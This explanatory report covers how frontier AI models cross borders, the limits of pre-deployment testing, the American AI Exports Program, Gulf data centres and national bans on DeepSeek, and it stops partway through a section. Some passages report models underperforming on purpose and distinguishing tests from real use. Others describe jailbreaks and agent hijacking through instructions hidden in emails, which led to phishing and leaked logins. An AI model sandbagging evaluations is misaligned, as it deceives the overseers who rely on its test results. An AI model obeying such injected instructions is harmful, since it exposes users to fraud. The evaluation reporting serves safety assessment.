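# Rapid Cross-Border Deployment of Advanced AI and the Institutions Proposed to Oversee It

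## How an AI model crosses borders and who can review it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time it is built. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text and code, answer scientific questions, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer, so a hospital, a bank and a fraudster may all use the same model. Few organisations can build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Of the notable models released in 2024 (roughly, those that set records, drew many citations or found a large public), 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, and almost every other country imports its frontier AI.

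Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the developer's own company. The home state is the country whose law directly governs the developer. A receiving state is any country where people use a model built elsewhere or are affected by it. A country with no customers still counts if someone abroad uses the model to defraud its citizens. The home state can give the developer orders or impose an export control, which is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A receiving state mostly has to rely on market access conditions, which are requirements a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it in the territory, wherever it was made.

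### Four routes into another country

How far these powers reach depends on how the model enters the country. Most often, the developer runs it as a service from servers abroad, and users send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay on the servers, so the developer keeps full control. It can open the service country by country, change the model's behaviour for everyone overnight, or switch it off, and its home state can compel it to do any of these. A receiving state can refuse entry, fine a local subsidiary, or order networks and app stores to block the service. But a blocking order applies only within its borders, and users can often get around it by disguising their location.

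Some customers want the model in a data centre on their own soil, usually to keep sensitive data in the country. Control then depends on the contract and on who controls access to the system. If the developer still operates the software, it can update or disable the model much as it would at home, but if a local firm operates it, changes need that firm's cooperation. The receiving state can inspect or seize the building or cut its electricity, which it cannot do with a service hosted abroad. The developer's home state can block the shipment of chips or weights beforehand and can later forbid the developer to support the installation, but it has no police on the site. Each additional site must also be guarded, and Bengio and colleagues report research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

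An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so the developer and its home state have little power to change or withdraw it after release. They can delay publication, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies afterward. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A receiving state can forbid its own offices or companies to use the model, as the national bans on Chinese models have done, but it can do little about a user abroad. The same features make open weights attractive to countries without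 a frontier developer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, a university can adapt it to a minority language, and no foreign supplier can cut either of them off.

Open-weight models also limit how long controls on closed models remain effective. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models matched the performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. A government that gets a dangerous closed model withdrawn may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by about half a year.

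The last route needs no local release. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, for example by browsing, filling in forms, running code or sending messages. A user in one country can set an agent running on servers in a second country, and it can act on a website in a third. The third country is a receiving state, but a market access condition would not apply because nobody has offered the model there. The website's operator can block an agent it recognises, but standard ways for agents to identify themselves are still under development. The developer or the user can restrict what the agent may do or shut it off. Engineers call such restrictions sandboxing, and one example is barring the agent from posting to the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing is no use when the task requires acting in the world. Shutting an agent down also does not undo a payment it has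 made or restore a file it has deleted.

### What a test before release can show

Since the power to withdraw a model is weak on some of these routes, much of the debate is about checks before release. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. It may be run by the developer or by an outside body such as an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models (the names vary, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). To test abilities, evaluators set tasks at which success would be alarming. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, which includes whether a model could copy itself across computers or greatly speed up AI research. To test safeguards, evaluators look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The British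 institute tests models before and after deployment and shares its findings with the companies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A model that completes a dangerous task in an evaluation has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no evaluation can set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because a better prompt, better tools or more time might bring out an ability that the test missed. When the AI Security Institute reran tests of agents on seven benchmarks with larger computing budgets, success rates rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A reassuring score may therefore not hold for an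 attacker with a larger budget than the evaluators used.

Models can also behave differently under test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation, and they report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Even when a model performs normally in a test, its score may predict little about its behavior in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. For example, some safeguards failed when users put a harmful request in the past tense. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*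 similarly says that the institute's results show what systems can do in controlled tests and are not an assessment of present real-world risk.

An AI system can also pass its tests in the country where it was developed and fail in the states that receive it. A model learns the patterns common in its training data, so its errors tend to be more frequent and less visible for populations that are scarce in that data. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, cancer-detection tools trained on patients in rich countries misdiagnose people in the Global South because the data left out darker skin tones and different disease profiles.

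Safeguards can fail in the same way. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. On 75 requests that the model could attempt in every language, it gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%, in the other five languages. The sample is small, and separate programs did the translating and grading, but chance alone is a poor explanation because none in 75 is compatible with a true rate of only up to about 4%. But in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which compares safety scores in English with scores across four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest drop was 0.12. Developers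 can therefore close most of the gap in the languages they work on, but someone has to check whether they have done so for others, such as Yoruba.

Few governments can review an advanced AI model on their own. Nine public bodies, including Kenya's, took part in a joint test of models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three published exercises of this kind and finds that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but has no documented model runs of its own. It may have been able to run the models, but its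 part in the testing is no evidence that it could repeat the test on its own when the next model comes out.

### Why a home state may review too little

If most receiving states cannot test models themselves, they depend on the home state's review. By standard economic reasoning, a home state that gets most of the benefit and bears little of the harm will review too little. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that advanced AI creates negative global externalities, meaning harms to people in other countries who had no say in the decision. Misuse and accidents cross borders, so a state's own regulation may fail to protect its residents from models built elsewhere. The geopolitical gains from AI may also make states reluctant to regulate their own developers.

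Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can release a model now or wait several months for a full review. Compared with waiting, early release brings the world 100 units of benefit and 120 units of expected harm. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 2% chance of 6,000 units of harm counts as 120.) The home state gets 60 units of the benefit, through profits, taxes and early use, and 12 units of the expected harm.

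| | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result of early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 60 | 12 | +48 |
| All other countries | 40 | 108 | −68 |
| World | 100 | 120 | −20 |

The home state gains 48 and releases the model, although the world loses 20. Because the home state gets 60% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm, it gains from early release as long as total harm is less than six times total benefit, or 600 in this example. The world as a whole loses once harm passes 100. If harm falls between 100 and 600, a self-interested home state will therefore make the wrong choice for everyone else, even if it is neither reckless nor mistaken about the risk.

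The argument depends on those two shares. If the home state bore 60% of the harm and received 60% of the benefit, its interests would align with the world's. The two shares may be close for some dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, because a country with many users and rich companies is itself a prime target. For other dangers, the home state does seem to bear a smaller share of the harm than of the benefit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that "downstream adopter states", which use AI without building it, are especially vulnerable because governments differ so widely in their ability to audit and monitor complex systems.

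Competition makes matters worse. If a second home state has a developer about to release a similar model, the first state gives up much of its benefit of 60 by waiting and may still suffer most of its harm of 12. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that nationally enforced standards are a promising way to govern deployment but work less well in this sort of race to the bottom. Companies can face a similar problem. In a mathematical model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, a system of roughly human ability across most tasks. Once the market is large enough, they race even though reaching that goal has negative expected value.

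Waiting can also do harm. If the benefit stays at 100 but the expected harm falls to 30, as it might for a modest upgrade to a model that testers already know well, early release leaves the world 70 better off, and the countries outside the home state share 13 of that. A delay loses the 70, and the people who would have benefited, such as patients who are instead diagnosed months later, are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If one receiving state had a veto and expected 1 unit of benefit and 3 of harm, it would block the release to save itself 2, and the world would lose 70. A reviewer that bears harm without sharing in the benefit therefore also errs, by being too cautious.

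Delay can also do more harm than release when the danger is real but the review is poor. If testing would catch only half of the original 120 of expected harm, waiting prevents 60 and loses 100. A review here has to remove at least five-sixths of the harm to justify the wait, which is a demanding standard given how much evaluations miss. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a much stronger case for speed. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. That calculation is about a technology that might save lives on an enormous scale, so it does not carry over to an ordinary product release, but a decision to delay an ordinary release should still count what is lost by waiting.

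Nobody has the real figures when the decision must be made. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Rules made early may not fit the risks that emerge, but waiting lets the technology reach people less willing to follow the rules.

### What oversight has to do

Reviewing a model used in many countries involves several distinct jobs. Someone must decide which abilities count as dangerous and how much risk is too much, then test models against those standards. Verification means having an outside party check that a state or company is keeping a commitment. This is hard because developers hold most of the evidence and rarely publish what they know about their training data or the safety problems they encountered. After release, authorities need to receive and share incident reports, which are notices from developers or users that an AI system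 has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Sharing these reports matters because a fault that appears in one country is present in every other country that uses the model. Finally, someone must be able to order a fix, restrict the model or withdraw it, or, if the weights are already public, help likely victims protect themselves.

Scholars divide the work of oversight differently. Ho and colleagues include monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, but have no separate category for emergencies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists emergency response as one of its seven models for an international body. It also points out that a state can forgo new institutions and rely on domestic rules that have effects abroad, such as export controls on chips. Other designs range from inspecting developers to jurisdictional certification, in which an international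 body certifies a state's regulation rather than each company or model.

These jobs are now split among many authorities, which causes both gaps and duplication. Gaps arise when each authority assumes that a matter belongs to another, or when a developer finds the country with the lightest rules. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that fragmented regulation encourages developers to do this. Safety institutes also duplicate each other's work using different tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both submitted models to the British institute, objected to the lack of a common standard with its American counterpart. Both problems can affect a single model. For example, two governments might check its hacking skills by different methods while nobody checks its safeguards in Yoruba.

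Merging everything into one authority would also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses which policy areas warrant international action by considering whether harms cross borders, whether firms can move to countries with laxer rules, whether governments differ in capacity, and whether incompatible rules hinder trade and safety. It finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias reduction. That ranking is reasonable, but it leaves the search for failures like the cancer misdiagnoses largely to national authorities, many of which cannot yet run the tests themselves.

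## The American AI Exports Program and the case for fast roll-out

Through the American AI Exports Program, US federal officials market complete packages of American AI to foreign governments and companies. President Trump ordered the program on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, the aims are to strengthen ties with allies, spread American standards and reduce the world's reliance on AI from "adversarial nations".

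The American AI Exports Program launched on 21 October 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page. The agency, the export-promotion arm of the Department of Commerce, took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that a Commerce official, David Fogel, said 78 was three times the expected number. But GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more. The number is a poor measure of foreign demand because applicants did not have to name a buyer.

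On 16 November 2026 the department designated a first group of 33 consortia, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents, and the program had become the American SI Exports Program. Some companies lead several consortia, so the list has only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. All 33 are "pre-set" consortia, standing teams whose packages officials offer worldwide as a menu. From 30 November the department planned to take applications from "on-demand" consortia, which form for a single deal and supply only what it needs.

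### What is in a package

A pre-set consortium must offer the "full stack", meaning every layer of technology from the chips to the finished product. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers and who may supply them. It bars companies based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

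| Layer | What it contains | Main rule on origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51% of the value should be American |
| Data | Tools to collect, clean and label data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | General or specialised AI models | Owner at least 51% owned and controlled by Americans |
| Security | Protection for the models, data and equipment | No supplier from a country of concern |
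| Applications | Products for fields such as health, farming or finance | No supplier from a country of concern |

In Salesforce's package, for example, the software runs on American cloud infrastructure, and Informatica manages the customer's data. The AI agents run on models from Salesforce or other companies, and customers use the agents through a platform called Agentforce. A tax office could buy the whole package to have agents answer taxpayers' letters.

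The ownership rules allow some foreign technology. A consortium can include a foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys, adapts and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the hardware or the model in its own country. GPPi's example is the French developer Mistral in a package for France. Neither exception covers countries of concern, so no package can contain a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

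### What designation brings and what it tests

Designation makes a consortium eligible for several kinds of help. American diplomats and trade officials can introduce it to foreign governments, advocate for it and feature its package at official events. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can prioritise its licence applications. Officials can also refer it to public lenders, and applicants may ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as war or expropriation. Faster licensing may be the most valuable benefit, since Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) mentions reports of licensing backlogs and departing staff at Commerce. But designation guarantees none of this. The bureau can still refuse a licence, each lender applies its own standards,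 and the buyer can choose another supplier.

Officials first check that a proposal is complete, aiming to finish within 14 business days. The Secretary of Commerce then consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and aims to decide within 60 days whether the package serves the national interest. The criteria are compliance with the program's rules, the potential to advance the order's aims, national security and cybersecurity. Officials do not use a fixed scoring formula, and GPPi warns that such loose criteria leave room for cronyism.

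None of these criteria requires a pre-deployment evaluation. An applicant does not have to show that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack, resists jailbreaks or gives sound answers in the buyer's language. The cybersecurity criterion covers whether intruders could steal the system or tamper with it, so a model could meet it and still give a nurse the wrong dose. Officials could ask for safety evidence under the national security criterion, which includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", but they don't have to.

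The program does even less to check whether a package suits the receiving country. An applicant must name a target market, identify the foreign competition there and explain why its offer would serve American interests. The applicant does not need a buyer, and until it has one, nobody can test the package in that buyer's hospitals or schools. The main local adjustment is that a consortium may follow cybersecurity standards suited to the target market instead of American ones.

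The models in these packages may well have passed tests run by their developers or a safety institute, but designation does not require it. Buyers could easily misunderstand this, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes a menu of "vetted" packages. A ministry without its own evaluators might assume that someone has checked whether the model is safe.

### Why sellers are in a hurry

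Rivalry with China is the motive American officials state most openly. "This is a race America has to win," Fogel said. The call for proposals favors packages meant for markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already well established. Chinese open-weight models are cheap to run, so a ministry that has to wait for an American system has an alternative.

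The same rivalry also slows exports. On the day Commerce designated the 33 consortia, it announced a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce judged that these countries posed a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted elsewhere, as Johnson explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Two of the three markets on GPPi's list became harder to supply as a result. The requirement exempts end users with headquarters in the United States if the seller files monthly reports, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without this licence, while an Indonesian competitor must apply for one.

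Lock-in is a separate motive, and it would exist without China. Once a health ministry has moved its records to an American platform, trained its staff and commissioned software for it, changing supplier means redoing much of that work. The supplier keeps the customer, and its home state gains influence over technical standards. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that the program would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure uses American "technology, standards, and values". GPPi suggests that Washington could also limit access to export-controlled parts of the stack to countries that buy the other layers from American firms.

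Exports also bring in a lot of money. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, a deal it values at tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). By comparison, the American trade surplus with Qatar in 2025 was $2.4 billion.

The companies have to recover what they have already spent. GPPi describes growing investor pressure on firms that have spent heavily on AI infrastructure, and a growing need for the leading developers to enter every viable market. Training a model costs the same whether people use it in one country or a hundred, so each new market helps recover that cost. The companies have little time to do this. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, which is within the range the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks,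 a two-month review takes up a third of the period in which customers have reason to pay for a better model.

### Why the United Arab Emirates wants speed too

Some receiving states are in just as much of a hurry. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants its economy to depend less on oil. The head of G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Exporting AI services requires a lot of computing power, and the UAE wanted American chips to provide it. Until 2025 the United States blocked large chip exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, as The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports.

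In May 2025, two months before the executive order, the US and UAE governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

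The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) outlines the agreement's conditions. The UAE must prevent the diversion of chips, the two governments will tighten checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power. The later deal with Qatar has similar terms on physical access, remote access and customers' identities. These conditions determine who can use the chips but don't specify how the models running on them should behave.

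That gap matters beyond the Gulf because Commerce expects the campus to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, an area that holds nearly half of the world's population. Users in Mumbai or Addis Ababa would get the model from servers in the UAE, which did not build it, under an agreement that their own governments had no part in negotiating.

The UAE's main selling point is how quickly it can build. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that state-backed bodies in the UAE plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, while in the United States projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection. The UAE needs this joint planning because the first gigawatt of new data-centre capacity alone would use almost three times as much electricity at full load as all the country's data centres do now.

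The US government has also moved faster over time. In 2025 it authorised the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips. In July 2026 it let the UAE's government and approved companies, including G42, import advanced chips without a licence, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The decision put the UAE in a favoured group of countries whose other members all belong to multilateral export control regimes.

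But putting so much computing power in one place created a target. In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Officials now plan to spread the later phases over several sites, some possibly underground, which will require more grid connections and backup power. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in October it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

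### Does the largest ecosystem win?

Much of the American case for speed depends on the prediction that the country whose technology has the most users will attract the most software developers, set the standards and earn the money to build the next generation. Latecomers would then find it hard to catch up. If this is right, a country that spends a few months on a review could lose its lead.

The prediction is most convincing for hardware. Data centres operate for years, engineers write software for particular chips, and a customer cannot quickly replace 100,000 of them. The prediction is much weaker for models. Salesforce's package can use its own models or other companies', so a customer may be able to change the model and keep everything else. Open-weight models tie users to their developer even less. A data centre full of American chips can also run a Chinese open-weight model, so the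 United States could lose the market for models even if it wins the one for hardware. This gives it a reason to sell the two as a package.

Customers can also foresee lock-in. GPPi says concern about digital sovereignty has grown in Europe since Washington announced the program. It recommends that European governments reduce their dependence on American technology and consider supporting other suppliers, even though this would cost more and mean using less capable systems for now. It also notes that the Clean Network initiative, an earlier American campaign against Chinese equipment in 5G mobile networks, had mixed results.

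It is also unclear how much the program adds to what companies would do anyway. GPPi notes that companies' existing sales channels seem to work well. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil urge the administration to use the program as a tool of economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. If most of the 33 consortia sell what they would have sold without help, the program will have done little to enlarge the American ecosystem.

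Even if the prediction is right, it justifies less haste than it seems to. Customers stay with a supplier mainly because of their data centres and software platforms, which they replace at most once every few years. New models arrive on those platforms every few months. A country could therefore sign a contract quickly and still test each new model before its hospitals switch to it. The American supplier would keep the customer in the meantime.

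### What waiting costs

The better argument for speed is that delay does the most harm to people whose services are worst. A well-staffed hospital can consult its own specialists instead of an AI system, but a rural clinic without specialists would have no advice at all. Delay may also fail to keep people safe. Criminals abroad will use whatever models they can get, so a country that withholds a new model from its banks and hospitals may leave them to defend themselves with older tools. People who cannot get the reviewed product may also turn to something worse, such as an open-weight model without safeguards.

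The harm from delay can add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's clinics see 600,000 patients a day and that an AI tool would prevent one serious mistake in every 10,000 visits. The tool would prevent 60 mistakes a day, so a 90-day review before roll-out would allow 5,400 preventable mistakes. But suppose the tool also introduces two serious mistakes in every 10,000 visits, as cancer detectors do when they misdiagnose patients unlike those in their training data. Immediate roll-out would then cause a net increase of 60 mistakes a day, or 5,400 over the same 90 days. The tool's record in its home country is not enough to determine which of these would happen.

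A short trial would do much less harm than either error. If a tenth of the clinics used the tool for ten days while doctors checked its advice, the trial would cover 600,000 visits. The doctors could expect to find about 60 mistakes prevented and, if the tool suited the population badly, about 120 introduced, a difference large enough to notice. If the tool worked well, withholding it from the other clinics for those ten days would have allowed 540 mistakes it could have prevented, a tenth as many as the long review would allow.

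A trial like this can catch mistakes that are fairly common and that doctors can recognise. It would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. A single such failure could harm people in many countries, so tests for these dangers have to come before release. But the model contains much the same information about biology wherever people use it, so one good evaluation could serve many receiving states, with extra checks of its safeguards in their languages. Each state could then limit its own review to a short local trial. The exports program provides neither the shared evaluation nor the local trials, and a country that cannot run its own trial has to trust the exporter.

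Fast adoption also makes a country dependent before it has prepared for losing access. In June 2026, a US order shut off Anthropic's most advanced models worldwide. Having the chips on its own soil protects a country only partly. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator abroad that starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies may need a new American authorisation for chips it has already installed. For a country that cannot make advanced chips, access on these terms may still be much better than no access. But it will need a second supplier or a way to run essential services without AI, and both are easier to arrange before those services have moved to the new system.

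## Chinese open-weight models and the national bans that followed

A country looking for a second supplier can turn to China, where leading developers give away the weights of models that are some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, made this option famous. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter or sell them, and it also offered R1 through a free app and website that ran on its own servers.

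DeepSeek's app was downloaded millions of times in a few days. The South China Morning Post's *Italy blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek, opens investigation into data use* describes panic on Wall Street that week over a chatbot built at a fraction of its competitors' cost. The model weights spread more slowly, but by September 2025 downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. American cloud companies helped the models spread, including Microsoft, which added R1 to Azure on 29 January so that customers could use it without sending anything to China.

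### How governments responded

The next day, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), ordered the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It had asked what DeepSeek did with users' personal data, and the companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Other governments followed, each under its own law.

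| Country | Date | Legal ground | What the measure covered | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Privacy | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | No fixed end date |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Security | Use by government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | No fixed end date |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Security | All DeepSeek products on federal government devices and systems | No fixed end date |
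| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Privacy | New downloads from app stores, but not the website or copies already on phones | Lifted on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Privacy | Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Left to the two companies |
| Czechia | 9 July 2025 | Security | Use in the state administration | No fixed end date |
| United States | 24 July 2026 | Supply chain security | Purchase and use by civilian federal agencies | Yearly review |

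Sources disagree about how long the Italian order lasts. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, calls it definitive, while datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, describes it as valid until the authority has investigated. A privacy regulator can bargain with a company that wants its users back, and South Korea got a quicker result this way. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and the regulator let downloads resume after ten weeks.

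The American order came a year and a half after R1. The Department of Commerce, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The order reaches further than the others because agencies must also remove other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security cited DeepSeek's servers in China, its collection of personal data and the Chinese state's access to private companies' infrastructure. These concerns fit DeepSeek's app, but they don't apply to another company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in the United States. The department also said the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but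 the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

All seven governments acted out of concern about where data went or whether officials could trust the software. None relied on a finding that R1 could help someone do serious harm.

### What a ban leaves untouched

An authority can block the DeepSeek app by ordering the company, app stores or network operators to cut off access, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer without an internet connection. A company in Milan could therefore keep running R1 on its own machines after the Italian order. The regulator had little reason to stop this, since no data would reach DeepSeek.

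Criminals can do the same. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, writes that the attacker used an openly available Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had by then allowed the DeepSeek app back into its app stores, but keeping it out would have made no difference.

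Banning the weights themselves might violate the constitutional protection of speech in the United States, since the models are freely available online, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan and another analyst, Daniel Remler, think discouraging government contractors from using Chinese models and publishing the flaws testers find in them would be more workable.

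Procurement rules reach beyond government offices, because a company with one federal contract may drop a banned model from all its work rather than run two systems. But buyers can avoid a banned model only if they know which products contain it. The coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and customers could not tell this from the name. One remedy is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product.

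A government could also order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most businesses that want it must rent machines or pay someone else to host it. Such an order would mostly affect law-abiding firms, since an attacker can rent machines abroad, and DeepSeek also released smaller versions of R1 that run on a laptop.

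Governments can also hold the user of a model responsible for what it does. Whoever trained the model, a bank that runs R1 still has to protect its customers' data, and a clinic that acts on a model's bad advice may have to compensate the patient. This liability gives companies a reason to test a model before relying on it. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, told congressional investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files for tampering. But liability does little to deter a hacker whom the police cannot identify.

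### What American evaluators found

Two of these levers work better if someone has tested the models. The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. The department also runs the export program described above, so it is publishing assessments of products that compete with those it promotes.

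CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of the 19 public and private benchmarks, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

The differences in security were much larger. Evaluators tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for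 the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly took a side in the announcement, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Competition may have affected what CAISI chose to measure and emphasise, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for emphasis to explain. Outsiders can also download the same weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

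CAISI's later work is more even-handed. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. The scores below are percentages. CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters for these tests to measure their full capabilities.

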